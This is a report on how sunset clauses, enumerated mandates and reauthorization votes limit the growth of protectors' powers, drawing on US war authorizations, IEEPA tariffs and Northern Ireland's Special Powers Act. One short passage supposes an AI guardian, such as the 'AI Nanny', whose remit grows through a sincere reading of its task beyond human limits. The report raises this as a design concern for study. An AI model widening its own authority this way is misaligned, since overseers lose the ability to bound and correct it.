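# Sunset clauses and enumerated mandates as limits on protective power

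## Why protectors' powers grow, and the three limits meant to stop it

Legislatures facing a war, a rebellion or a wave of terrorism often give some body exceptional powers to deal with it. The body may be an executive, a security agency, an occupying state or, in some proposals, an AI system. This report calls any such body a "protector", and its "remit" is what it may lawfully do and on which matters. Drafters who fear that the remit will outgrow the danger have three main devices: a list of powers, an end date, and a vote to renew.

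In April 1922, amid widespread political violence, the Parliament of Northern Ireland passed its *Civil Authorities (Special Powers) Act*. The Act let the minister of home affairs "take all such steps and issue all such orders as may be necessary" to keep the peace. Section 12 limited it to "one year and no longer, unless Parliament otherwise determines". Parliament renewed it every year until 1928, then for five years. In an answer in the UK Parliament's *Special Powers Act* record, William Whitelaw, the British minister who later reviewed the Act, said that a new Act of 1933 kept the law in force until Parliament otherwise determined. The law therefore no longer expired if Parliament did nothing. By the late 1920s, according to Patrick Maume's encyclopedia entry *Special Powers Act*, the government was using the law less to restore order than to suppress republican opinion. Westminster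 repealed it in 1973, but many of its provisions survived in that year's replacement.

### Two causes of growth

Powers give their holders budget, status and freedom of action, which holders will try to keep. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, calls the American form of this "power-guarding". Presidents read security statutes broadly, read the limits in them narrowly, and veto bills that would cut them back. He cites the former official Morton Halperin's observation that presidents have almost always opposed bills limiting presidential power, even when they agreed with the substance. Lauenroth argues that presidents are also helped because courts decline to review security decisions, legislators fear blame if something goes wrong, and secrecy keeps legislators from seeing much of what they would need to judge.

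Self-interest does not fully explain why powers last, however, because some last even when their holders are willing to give them up. In 2021 President Biden supported repealing the 2002 law that had authorized the Iraq war. The House voted for repeal by 268 to 161, but the Senate did not vote on it, so the law remained in force.

The mandate itself is the other cause of growth. Alexander Hamilton described how in *The Federalist 25*, which argued against a constitutional ban on peacetime armies (Hamilton, 1787). If the government could keep troops only while the danger that caused it to raise them continued, he asked, "Who shall judge of the continuance of the danger?" It would have to be the government, which could then keep its troops for as long as it supposed public safety to be in any degree of jeopardy. Hamilton wanted to show that the ban would be useless, and he pointed to Pennsylvania,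 whose bill of rights condemned standing armies in peacetime but which had decided to raise troops over disorders in one or two counties. His reasoning also applies to a protector acting in good faith, because no danger ever disappears entirely and each remaining one seems to fall within the mandate.

His other example, Massachusetts after Shays's Rebellion, the armed uprising of 1786–87, is weaker than he made it seem. Hamilton wrote that the state still kept a paid corps. His modern editors add that the legislature had ordered that force for only six months, and that the governor had discharged all the troops in the two affected counties by mid-September, three months before Hamilton published.

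Modern records make it hard to tell whether a president expands his powers because he wants a free hand or because he believes he must stop the next attack. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress turned down President Bush's request for authority to "deter and pre-empt" any future terrorism and authorized force only against those behind the attacks and those who had harbored them. Presidents have since invoked that law nearly forty times, for action in Somalia, Yemen, Libya, Niger and elsewhere, and finally against the Islamic State, a group that a large consensus of scholars thought the law did not cover. Lauenroth sees this as the executive reading the law expansively. He also reports the legal scholar Jennifer Daskal's view that President Obama fell back on the old law as a last resort because Congress would not write a new one.

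Voters or legislators can try to deal with self-interest by choosing more scrupulous protectors. That does little about growth that comes from the mandate itself, and may even speed it up, because a conscientious protector looks harder for threats.

Protectors' powers can grow without overreach, because a real new threat justifies some new power. The law article *Accommodating Emergencies* argues against the popular "ratchet" theory, which holds that each emergency leaves the executive permanently stronger. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would have given them.

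### What each limit is for

An enumerated mandate is meant to limit growth in scope by listing the protector's powers or purposes and denying whatever the list leaves out. Northern Ireland's Act was close to the reverse. Under section 2(4), anyone who did something calculated to harm the peace committed an offence even if no regulation mentioned it. The minister could also write further regulations himself, and he and his successors wrote over a hundred. A regulation introduced internment, or detention without trial, on 1 June 1922, less than eight weeks after the Act passed, and the government interned 732 people from 1922 to 1924. The one-year limit did not prevent any of this because it governed only how long the Act lasted.

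A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. It is meant to limit growth in duration by changing what happens if nobody acts. An ordinary statute continues until the legislature repeals it, while one with a sunset clause stops. This also changes how many votes it takes to end a power. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020) traces sunset clauses in English statutes to at least 1500, and notes that the Acts suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention before a court, lasted five months on average between 1689 and 1777.

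Reauthorization is a decision by the renewing body, usually a legislature, to renew a power that would otherwise end. Requiring it is meant to stop powers from growing without review. First Branch Forecast's *Sunsetting the Politics of Terror* argues that it puts the burden on those who want the power to make the case for it again. Lynch (2017), a former chief counsel to the House subcommittee that handled surveillance law, dislikes sunset clauses. In *The Virtue of Sunsets?*, she complains of missed deadlines and wasted floor time, but she still grants that expiry dates make Congress legislate and teach ordinary members about programs whose routine oversight happens behind closed doors.

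Lauenroth argues that a limit on time is far more potent than a limit on object or purpose, which a determined executive can stretch. His main evidence is the war authorizations of 2001 and 2002, which had limits of purpose but no end date, so his claim about what a date would have done is counterfactual. It is plausible for a Congress where either party may win the next vote. Northern Ireland is a harder case for him. Only unionists attended the debate that introduced the Act, because nationalist members were boycotting the new parliament, and an annual end date meant little while the majority that had wanted the Act also decided whether to renew it.

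### The army money rule and the Sedition Act

Article I of the US Constitution lets Congress raise and support armies, but forbids it to appropriate money for that use "for a longer Term than two Years". The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 2* (2024) describes how the Convention of 1787 came to limit the duration of funding rather than the size of the army. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts proposed a cap of two or three thousand men in peacetime, and the delegates voted it down. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina then proposed limiting the money to one year at a time, as Parliament did in England. A committee recommended two years. Gerry said he could see no reason for the longer period. Roger Sherman answered that it matched elections to the House, and that Congress might not be sitting in time for a yearly renewal.

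Hamilton's defence of the clause in *The Federalist 26* (1787) is an early and full statement of what a renewal vote is supposed to do. At least every two years, Congress would have to deliberate on keeping an army and vote on it "in the face of their constituents". The party out of power would use each debate to criticise the majority, and the public would hear the criticism. An army big enough to threaten liberty would take years to build, so a conspiracy to build one would have to survive several elections.

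One of Hamilton's opponents, the pseudonymous "Federal Farmer", predicted that Congress, having once raised an army, would go on paying for it. Others said that an executive with enough soldiers could do without Congress's money. Hamilton asked how anyone could assemble such a force unnoticed in peacetime. He conceded that if a real war made it necessary, that was a calamity with "neither preventative nor cure".

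The Federal Farmer was right that the army would stay, as the United States has kept a large permanent one since the Second World War. Hamilton also correctly predicted that Congress would keep holding votes on military funding. Lawrence, Nevitt and Powell (2026), in *Shutdown Reform's Constitutional Blind Spot*, find that Congress has for the most part debated and funded the armed forces every year since ratification, and that its refusals of money helped end the Vietnam War.

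A narrow reading of the clause weakened it. In 1904 the Solicitor General, a senior government lawyer, advised that the two-year limit covered only raising and supporting armies in the strict sense, not the guns and equipment that make them effective. The Attorney General relied on that opinion in 1948 to allow longer funding for aircraft. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this reading, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3* (2024). In 2025 Congress appropriated $156 billion in military funding for four years. Just Security's *The Constitution's Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power*, which argues for reviving the clause, roughly estimates that this law reduced the share of military funding that complies with the clause from 83 to 68 percent. Both figures depend on rejecting the 1904 opinion. Time limits can therefore be stretched in the way Lauenroth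 describes for limits of purpose, when someone has to decide what they apply to.

A bill before Congress in 2026 would reverse the default that funding lapses when Congress fails to act. To prevent government shutdowns, it would fund agencies automatically in 14-day periods that renew until Congress acts. Lawrence and colleagues argue that this would be unconstitutional for the army, whose appropriations the Constitution limits to two years, because the bill itself would be the appropriation and it has no end date. In the 1980s the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, reached the opposite conclusion, reasoning that each automatic period would count as a new appropriation.

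The Sedition Act of 1798 is a clear early example of a power that expired on schedule. It made it a crime to publish false, scandalous and malicious writing against the government. According to Middle Tennessee State University, it targeted editors of newspapers that supported the opposition Democratic-Republicans. It protected President John Adams and Congress, where his Federalist party had the majority, but not Vice-President Thomas Jefferson, who belonged to the opposition. The Act expired on March 3, 1801, the last day of Adams's term, so that a hostile successor could not use it against the Federalists.

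The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Federalists and the Sedition Act* describes how the Federalists tried to renew the Sedition Act early in 1801, after Jefferson's side had won the elections. The House rejected the renewal bill by 53 votes to 49, so three votes the other way would have passed it. Every Republican opposed it, as did four Federalists, none of whom had voted for the original Act. The expiry date mattered, but so did the Federalists' election defeat, and nobody expected the new administration to enforce such a law.

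### Reading what happens at an expiry date

When the date arrives, one of four things can happen to a power.

- It can end, as the Sedition Act did. Canada's special investigative powers against terrorism ended on March 1, 2007, after the opposition parties defeated a three-year extension. An ending that comes about because nobody renewed the power in time is a lapse.
- The renewing body can narrow it. Lauenroth's example is Section 702, the law under which US agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants; its 2017 renewal added privacy protections for Americans.
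- The renewing body can renew it unchanged. Parliament in London did so each year with the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 until it repealed that law in 2011. In Israel the Knesset renews a state of emergency every year, and Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes the renewal as increasingly routine.
- The renewing body can widen it or make it permanent. Northern Ireland's five-year renewal of 1928 counts as widening, since it lengthened the interval between votes, and the 1933 Act is a conversion, the re-enactment of a temporary power as permanent law. Congress did the same in 2006 with most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it had passed after September 11.

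A new name can also conceal a conversion. Hamilton gives the example of the Spartans, whose law barred anyone from being made admiral twice. When their allies demanded Lysander back, the Spartans appointed him vice-admiral and gave him the admiral's real power. Anyone counting how many powers ended therefore has to check what replaced them.

Counting renewals also misleads because a renewal may be correct when the threat is still there. Defenders of the Special Powers Act said that an armed conspiracy against the state continued, and the Irish Republican Army did mount a border campaign from 1956 to 1962. They also pointed out that the Irish government in Dublin had used military tribunals with power to impose death sentences. Their case was stronger in some years than in others, and a count of renewals does not show which years those were.

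Legislators attach sunset clauses to the powers that frighten people, often to win over doubters. *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) takes this argument furthest: when worried legislators insist on an end date, they make a harsh law easier to pass, and the law stays because the later review corrects little. Lauenroth replies that his opponents mistake correlation for causation. He has a point, because the powers that carry end dates were contentious from the start. A proper test of Berman's claim would need equally contested powers that passed without an end date, but the most contested powers may not have passed without one.

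A coming renewal may also restrain a protector well before anyone votes. Lauenroth expects an executive that fears losing a power to read it narrowly and to be open about its use. Voting records would not show that effect, so a string of unchanged renewals could follow either a good deal of self-control or none. Every version of Section 702 has had an end date, and individuals at the FBI still misused it.

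An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI system that holds authority over people to protect them, for instance from more dangerous AI. The researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny" is one such proposal. Even if a guardian did not care about budget or status, its remit could still grow in the way Hamilton described, through a sincere reading of its task. Legislatures designed the list, the date and the vote for human protectors, who need pay, staff and some public consent. It is unclear how far those limits would restrain a protector that needs none of these things.

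## Listing what the protector may do

An enumerated mandate usually lists purposes, means, targets or places. The 2002 law that authorized the Iraq war listed purposes, one of which was to defend the United States against the "continuing threat posed by Iraq". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the usual basis for American sanctions, lists means. Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, he may "investigate", "regulate", "prohibit" and take six other listed actions. The authorization of force that Congress passed after September 11 lists targets. The Constitution names a place when it lets Congress govern the District of Columbia. Primus (2014) notes in *The Limits of Enumeration* that Congress can use that power to write a fire code for the District but not one for Delaware.

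A grant stays open on whatever it does not list. The 2001 authorization named targets but no places, which is how it could reach as far as Niger. Lists also age differently. A list of targets goes out of date when a group splits or renames itself, and a list of means when someone invents a new tool. A list of purposes lasts longest because it commits the protector to least, since almost any act might serve the purpose. (Goertzel's AI Nanny, with its list of goals, would have a mandate of this kind.)

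Drafters must also decide whether to list what the protector may not do or rely on the list of powers to exclude it. Primus calls the edge of a power, such as the District's boundary, an internal limit. An external limit is a separate prohibition on something the power would otherwise permit. For example, Congress could once have used its power over the District to hold whites-only elections there, but the Fifteenth Amendment now prohibits this. A prohibition applies even when someone interprets the power broadly. However, a reader with a stake in the outcome may treat everything not forbidden as allowed, an objection Hamilton raised in 1788 to adding a bill of rights. Drafters can address this objection by stating that the prohibitions do not expand the protector's powers.

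According to *Does Anybody Else Suffer from Enumerationism* (2025), the drafters of Germany's postwar constitution, the Basic Law, left out open-ended "general clauses" because Hitler's regime had abused the ones in the Weimar Constitution. They also kept the principle that the state may act only on the basis of a law, nearly always a statute from the elected legislature. A German official therefore usually needs a statute as well as a power on the list.

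The last choice is who judges whether an act falls within the list. Under the 2001 authorization, the president decides, because he may use force against those "he determines" were responsible. If the protector is the only judge, a list can guide a conscientious protector but cannot stop a mistaken or ambitious one. A list binds only if someone else can judge whether an act falls outside it and stop that act in time. That person also has to know how the protector interprets the list. The public did not know this when the government secretly stretched Section 215 of the Patriot Act to cover bulk telephone records.

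### Broad nouns and analogy

Congress passed the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force three days after the 9/11 attacks. Congressional Digest's *Legislative Background on War Authority* records a unanimous vote in the Senate and a vote of 420 to 1 in the House. The authorization lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those who "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or who harbored the people who did, according to the text in Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks*.

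Stephen Preston, then general counsel of the Department of Defense, explained in his April 2015 speech *The Legal Framework for the United States' Use of Military Force* how the executive had developed its reading of these words step by step.

1. Soon after taking office in 2009, the Obama administration told the judges hearing Guantánamo prisoners' cases that it could detain members and supporters of al-Qaeda, the Taliban "or associated forces" fighting the United States or its partners. It drew on principles from the law of war.
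2. The federal appeals court in Washington adopted that reading. Congress endorsed it in the defense act for fiscal 2012, though only for detention.
3. In 2012 Preston's predecessor, Jeh Johnson, defined an associated force as an organized armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and was also fighting the United States or its partners.
4. In 2014 the administration applied the 2001 law to the Islamic State, or ISIS, which had by then broken with al-Qaeda's leaders.

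The 2001 law does not contain the words "associated forces", as Human Rights First's *Authorizing the Use of Force Against ISIS* objected. Preston based his case for the fourth step on the group's history. Its founder had pledged allegiance to Osama bin Laden in 2004, and American troops had fought his followers for years when they called themselves al-Qaeda in Iraq. Preston argued that a group already covered by the law remained covered after quarrelling with its allies, because otherwise the enemy would control the law's scope by splitting into factions. He said this reading had added no new terrorist groups to the list.

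He was right that a list of names is of little use if a group can escape it by falling out with an ally. But the criterion changed at each step. The 2001 text covers those connected to the September 11 attacks, while Johnson's test covers those who fight beside al-Qaeda. For ISIS, it was enough that the group had once fought beside al-Qaeda, although its pledge to al-Qaeda came three years after the attacks.

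Preston said officials did not add a group lightly. The most senior levels of government made the decision after lawyers had reviewed it, and the Pentagon regularly briefed Congress on operations. But no one outside the executive had to agree to the addition. Judges examined the phrase in detention cases because prisoners can petition a court, but the target of an air strike has little chance to do so.

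Preston also cited the 2002 Iraq authorization, which Congress had aimed mainly at Saddam Hussein's government. He said the executive had always understood it to cover helping a stable, democratic Iraq and dealing with terrorist threats from there, and that it therefore authorized operations against ISIS in Iraq and, where necessary, in Syria. The "threat posed by Iraq" had expanded from the Iraqi government to anyone operating from Iraqi territory, and then to justify operations in Syria.

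Congress has since repealed the 2002 law. After the failed attempt of 2021, the House voted for repeal again in 2022 and the Senate passed its own bill in 2023, but neither became law. In 2025 the Senate added a repeal to the annual defense bill by unanimous consent, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025). President Trump signed the bill, which also ended the 1991 authorization for the Gulf War, on December 18. FCNL's *Empowered and Audacious Win* (2026), published by a Quaker lobbying group, calls this the first repeal of a war authorization since Congress withdrew the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, the legal basis for the Vietnam War, 55 years earlier. One motive was fear that presidents would stretch the 2002 law further. On a Lawfare podcast, Loren Voss described concern in both parties about how presidents might use it. The repeal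 came 22 years after Hussein fell, and Congress left the 2001 authorization in force.

### Implied powers

An implied power is a power that is not on the list but that a reader infers because it helps to carry out a listed one. This can happen even when the list contains no vague nouns. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress could charter a national bank, although the Constitution's list of congressional powers does not mention banks. Chief Justice John Marshall began by conceding the principle of enumeration, writing that everyone accepted that the federal government "can exercise only the powers granted to it" (quoted in a 2026 review of Primus's book *The Oldest Constitutional Question*).

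Marshall then upheld the bank. Congress may tax, borrow and pay armies, all of which require moving money around the country, and a bank helps with that. The Constitution also lets Congress make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its powers. Maryland argued that "necessary" meant indispensable. Marshall took it to mean suitable and plainly adapted to a legitimate end, so long as the Constitution did not forbid it. The government therefore had to show only that the bank was useful, not that it could not manage without one.

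A power can be implied from a listed one through a chain of steps, and the list does not limit the number of steps. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), one of the Court's rare refusals to accept such a chain, the government defended a federal ban on guns near schools under the power to regulate interstate commerce. It argued that guns in schools lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs and discourages travel, and that they disrupt education, which makes workers less productive. Five of the nine justices rejected this argument because they could not think of anything Congress would be unable to regulate if they accepted it.

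Congress soon passed the ban again, this time limited to guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it. Nearly every gun has crossed a state line at some point, so the new version, which Primus calls a workaround, left the ban much as it was.

Primus also collects powers that the Court has inferred from the structure of the Constitution without tying them to any listed power. They include implicit powers in foreign affairs and, at the extreme, the power to do everything necessary to save the federal government from destruction. This last power should worry anyone drafting a protector's mandate, because a protector that exists to prevent destruction can describe almost any measure as necessary for that purpose. A court would also have no listed power to test the measure against, as it does with a bank charter.

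### When the purpose supplies the power

The clearest statement that an institution's purpose can itself give it power comes from the United Nations. In 1956 the General Assembly sent a force to the Middle East to supervise a ceasefire after the Suez crisis, and in 1960 the Security Council authorized a larger operation in the Congo. Some member states refused to pay for them. In 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which the UN Charter obliges members to bear.

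The objectors relied on the Charter's list of who may do what. Article 43 provides for agreements by which member states will supply troops to the Security Council. Since the Council had made none, they argued, it could not incur military costs in other ways. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice rejected this view as too narrow because it would leave the Council "impotent in the face of" an emergency. The Court inferred the Council's powers from what it would need.

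The International Court of Justice tested the spending against the UN's purposes, the first of which is international peace and security. It called these purposes "broad indeed", though not unlimited. It held that when the UN takes action it can plausibly call appropriate to one of them, the action is presumed to be within its powers. Even if the wrong UN body had acted, the members might still have to pay. The court found by nine votes to five that the costs were expenses of the organization.

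The judges also noted that the UN, unlike many states, has no procedure for deciding whether an official act is valid. In 1945 the Charter's drafters had rejected proposals to make the Court its final interpreter, so each UN body must, "in the first place at least", determine its own jurisdiction. This strengthens the effect of a broad purpose and a presumption of validity, because the body that claims a power also decides whether it serves the purpose.

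Sir Percy Spender, who voted with the majority, warned in a separate opinion that a majority of members could in practice take the organization beyond its powers, and that repeatedly doing so should not count as a proper reading of the Charter. The peacekeepers did work within limits. The Middle East force entered Egypt with the Egyptian government's consent, and its mandate gave it only the rights its functions required. The judges relied on that consent in finding that the operation was not an enforcement action, which only the Security Council could have ordered. The host state's consent thus provided some of the restraint that an outside court would have provided in a national system.

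### Two words in an emergency statute

In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs. He set a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, and the total on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 percent. The nine verbs in the Act do not include "tax". The government relied on "regulate", which the Act applies to "importation" among other things.

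On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the Act does not authorize tariffs. The majority gave each verb in the Act's list its own meaning, reasoning that if "regulate" covered every way of controlling imports, the other eight verbs would be "wasted ink". When Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and usually sets caps or time limits. The government could not name one statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax, and it conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which may regulate the trading of securities, cannot tax it. The Act's verbs also apply to exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

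Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues added that a president who claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authorization from Congress, even in an emergency. The three liberal justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough.

Everyone agreed that the president could use the Act to ban all imports from a country, so Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasonably argued in dissent that it was odd if the president could not let the goods in and charge for them. The majority answered that a tariff is a different kind of power, because it raises money for the Treasury from domestic importers. Kavanaugh may have been right about the dictionary meaning, since charging for imports is one way of regulating them. But the majority's reading lets drafters rely more on the list they write, because on Kavanaugh's view a list that includes one drastic power also includes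 milder ones that no one wrote down.

Congress had been warned that a court might read these words to allow tariffs. The Act's predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, was meant for sanctions on wartime enemies. In 1971 President Nixon imposed a temporary 10 percent surcharge on imports under other laws, and his government invoked the 1917 Act only when importers sued. A specialist court upheld the surcharge in 1975 under the same two words. Two years later a House committee complained that presidents had used the old Act's "open-endedness" to turn it into something different from what Congress had envisioned. Congress then put "regulate" and "importation" into the new Act without a clause excluding tariffs, though one would probably have settled the matter.

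The Court had not always read the Act so strictly. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the justices let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, although they found no specific authorization for it in the Act or in an older hostage law. They relied on the general direction of Congress's legislation and on Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements. On that approach, a protector gains a power that is not on the list by using it for long enough without objection.

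Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, raised a different problem with outside readers. Some of his colleagues who now read "regulate" narrowly had interpreted protective language broadly in earlier cases. They would have let the health agency regulate evictions nationwide under a power to prevent the spread of disease, and let the workplace-safety agency require vaccination or an equivalent for 84 million people under a duty to promote "safe and healthful working conditions". They had reasons for treating the cases differently, but a drafter cannot know which judges will read the list or how.

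The ruling also took time. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but suspended their rulings during the appeals, so the government kept collecting them, as SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports. By February 2026 it had collected billions of dollars, and the Court did not say whether or how the government must refund the money.

President Trump responded to the ruling with an executive order, according to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. Kavanaugh thought that Trump could impose most of the same tariffs under other laws, and named five. Those laws have conditions that the emergency act lacks. One permits a surcharge of up to 15 percent for 150 days, and others require an investigation first. Even if every tariff had returned under another statute, the ruling would have moved the president from a power with no ceiling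 to powers that mostly have one. That is a gain from listing the president's powers, though a much smaller one than ending the tariffs.

### Does enumeration limit anything?

Primus makes the most thorough case that listing powers limits very little. *Enumeration and My Discontent* (2025) describes two rules in the conventional view. Congress may act only on powers listed in the Constitution, and those powers together add up to less than a general power to make laws. Primus accepts the first rule, properly understood, and rejects the second. He observes that permission to have chocolate, vanilla or strawberry ice cream is no narrower than permission to have ice cream if those are the only flavors in the freezer.

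The history he recounts supports his argument. He finds that the Supreme Court enforced no internal limit on Congress from the New Deal of the 1930s until *Lopez*, and that even after *Lopez* Congress could pursue almost any regulatory project for which it had the political will. The constraints on Congress have come from elections, the need to get a bill through two chambers and past the president, and prohibitions such as those in the Bill of Rights. In another paper, *Why Enumeration Matters*, Primus (2014) suggests that Americans repeat the maxim about enumerated powers partly as a ritual that ties them to their past, much as the British still describe the monarch as a lawmaker.

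The freezer example also shows how a list can widen without anyone reinterpreting it. In 1790, much of what Americans made and bought never left their state. As the states' economies became more connected, the power over interstate commerce came to cover more farms, factories and hospitals, though its wording stayed the same. A protector's list could widen in the same way if more of life affected the listed danger.

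Lash (2014), in *The Sum of All Delegated Power*, replies that the Constitution's text does convey a limit. The listed powers must add up to less than all possible power, so any theory that lets Congress regulate every subject has to be wrong. Because this argument is about what the text means, it can be correct even if Primus is right that judges have rarely enforced that limit. Primus claims only that nothing in the idea of a list prevents federal power from becoming unlimited, not that it has become so.

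For a drafter, a better reply is that Primus studied an unusually hard case. The Constitution's list had to serve a permanent government with very broad powers, including power over commerce, and for decades judges had little wish to enforce it. The tariff case involved a narrower list for one official, and neighbouring statutes showed how Congress writes when it means to allow tariffs. The judges in that case were willing to enforce the list and did so, though late. Counting court rulings may also understate the effect of enumeration, because it leaves out the unknown number of measures that officials dropped after a lawyer told them they lacked the power. Primus thinks the idea of a limited Congress came close to destroying the 2010 health-insurance law, and that example at least shows that legislators cannot safely ignore the idea.

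James Madison may have drawn a related lesson at the Convention of 1787, where he seems to have favored a longer list of congressional powers, plausibly because he wanted Congress to stay within it. If a list omits a power that a protector obviously needs, sympathetic readers have a reason to treat that power as implied, and they can later use the same reasoning to imply others.

### A test for a draft list

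These questions, put to each clause of a draft, will find most of the weak points:

1. What is the furthest act that a willing lawyer could bring under the clause's broadest word?
2. Which of purposes, means, targets and places does the clause leave open?
3. Does an express prohibition cover the act that its critics fear most?
4. Who besides the protector reads the clause, and will they know how the protector reads it?
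5. Can that reader stop an act, and what goes on in the meantime?

The broadest word in the main clause of the 2001 authorization is "organizations", and a lawyer in 2001 could have foreseen that groups might later join al-Qaeda or break away from it. The clause limits targets and, loosely, purpose, but it sets no geographic limit and allows all "necessary and appropriate force", which the executive took to include years of detention. It prohibits nothing, and the president decides who is covered and can keep his reasoning secret. Judges can intervene for prisoners, but Congress can stop an operation only by passing a law, which the president may veto.

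A tighter version of the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force would name al-Qaeda and the Taliban and list the countries where the president may use force. The president could add a group or country by public notice, but the addition would expire after 60 days unless Congress approved it. The law would also state that a group is not covered merely because it once belonged to a named one. Under these terms, the president could have begun bombing ISIS in 2014 but would have had to stop within 60 days unless Congress approved.

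The drawback of the tighter clause is that Congress might not have voted at all. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, lawmakers of both parties supported an authorization for the war on ISIS, but more than two years after the president had welcomed the idea, they still had not passed one. Under the tighter clause, that inaction would have ended a campaign many of them wanted, while under the 2001 text the campaign could continue.

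## Setting an end date

A date is much harder to stretch through interpretation than a list of powers, which is why the tighter version of the 2001 authorization put a 60-day limit on additions. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that permanent and temporary statutes differ formally only in what happens if nobody acts, because legislators can repeal a permanent statute and renew a temporary one.

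End dates matter mainly when legislatures find it hard to act. *Sunsetting Judicial Opinions* (Katyal, 2004) argues that they do, and that bad or outdated laws therefore stay in force for years. In 1789 the first US Congress debated whether a tax on imports needed an end date. Some members thought it unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block the repeal. James Madison also wanted an end date, and Congress adopted his proposal.

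When a temporary law expires, the older law applies again, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing Surveillance Laws in An Era of Sunset Provisions* notes. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* builds on this with a model in which renewal depends on whether certain key actors can accept the underlying permanent law, not on the temporary policy itself. An expired war authorization may leave the president without authority from Congress in the middle of a war, while an expired surveillance rule may only return agencies to a slower procedure. Drafters of a sunset clause therefore have to consider which law will apply after the end date, as well as the date itself.

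### Ending a power that the president wants to keep

If Congress passes a bill to repeal a permanent power and the president vetoes it, two thirds of each chamber must vote to override the veto. With everyone voting, that takes 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators. The president can therefore keep the power with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

If the same power has an end date, it expires then unless both chambers pass a renewal, so 218 representatives can end it by voting no. In the Senate, 41 members can usually do so, because it takes 60 votes to close debate on an ordinary bill. (Forty, the number Lauenroth gives, is one too few, because the other 60 senators could close debate.) The president cannot prevent this, because there is no bill to veto.

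Congress once had another way to take powers back. For decades it wrote "legislative vetoes" into statutes, which let one or both chambers cancel an executive decision by a resolution that never went to the president. The immigration statute, for example, let either chamber overrule the attorney general when he allowed a deportable person to stay. The House used this power against Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that such a vote was an act of lawmaking because it changed a person's legal rights. Both chambers therefore had to pass it and present it to the president. The ruling applied far beyond immigration. Congress had reserved the right to end a president's declared emergency by a resolution he could not veto, and in 1985 it had to replace this with a resolution he could veto.

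Since *Chadha*, an end date has been the main way for one chamber of Congress to take a power away against the president's wishes, though Congress can still refuse money. Lauenroth uses past votes to show how much difference it could make. In 2020 the Trump administration cited the 2002 Iraq authorization to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Congress then passed a resolution against unauthorized hostilities with Iran, by 55 to 45 in the Senate and 227 to 186 in the House. President Trump vetoed it, and the Senate majority was 12 votes short of two thirds. If the 2002 law had been about to expire, Lauenroth argues, the same majorities could have renewed it with a clause excluding Iran. Trump would have had to accept the clause or lose the whole law, because a president cannot strike out part of a bill. Likewise, the House majority that voted for repeal in 2021 could have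 ended an expiring law by refusing to renew it, without any action by the Senate.

The weakness in this argument is its assumption that members would have voted the same way if their votes had carried different consequences. A member takes little risk by voting for a resolution that the president will certainly veto. Voting to let a war authorization expire is riskier, and if the model in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* is right, some members would have switched sides once the authorization could actually lapse. The 2021 vote is better evidence because President Biden supported repeal and members had reason to think their votes would count.

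Lauenroth makes a similar inference about Section 702. The January 2018 renewal passed the House 256 to 164 and the Senate 65 to 34, and the April 2024 renewal passed 273 to 147 and 60 to 34. All four majorities were below two thirds, so he suggests that the privacy protections in those laws might not have survived a veto as separate bills. But members voted on the protections and the surveillance power together, and some who voted no wanted stronger protections and might well have supported a separate privacy bill.

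A sunset can end a power that most of Congress wants to keep, since 59 senators and the whole House can favor renewal and still lose. This weakens part of Lauenroth's defence of sunsets. He answers the objection that Congress may be too gridlocked to renew a necessary power by saying that democracies run on majority rule and that a needed power should be able to win a majority. He concedes in a note that giving so small a minority this power could be "somewhat problematic". A permanent law lets a minority allied with the president keep a power, while a sunset lets a minority end it, so a drafter who cannot have majority rule in either case has to decide which mistake would be worse. It may be keeping the power too long in the case of detention without trial, and losing it in the case of a program that watches for an imminent attack. Tuccille (2026) points out in *Congress Should Be in No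 Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702 Surveillance Powers* that Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 although Republicans controlled both chambers.

### The reverse veto

The United Nations Security Council had the same problem in a purer form, because any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a substantive resolution. A resolution also needs nine votes from the fifteen members. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq with no end date. Lifting it required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

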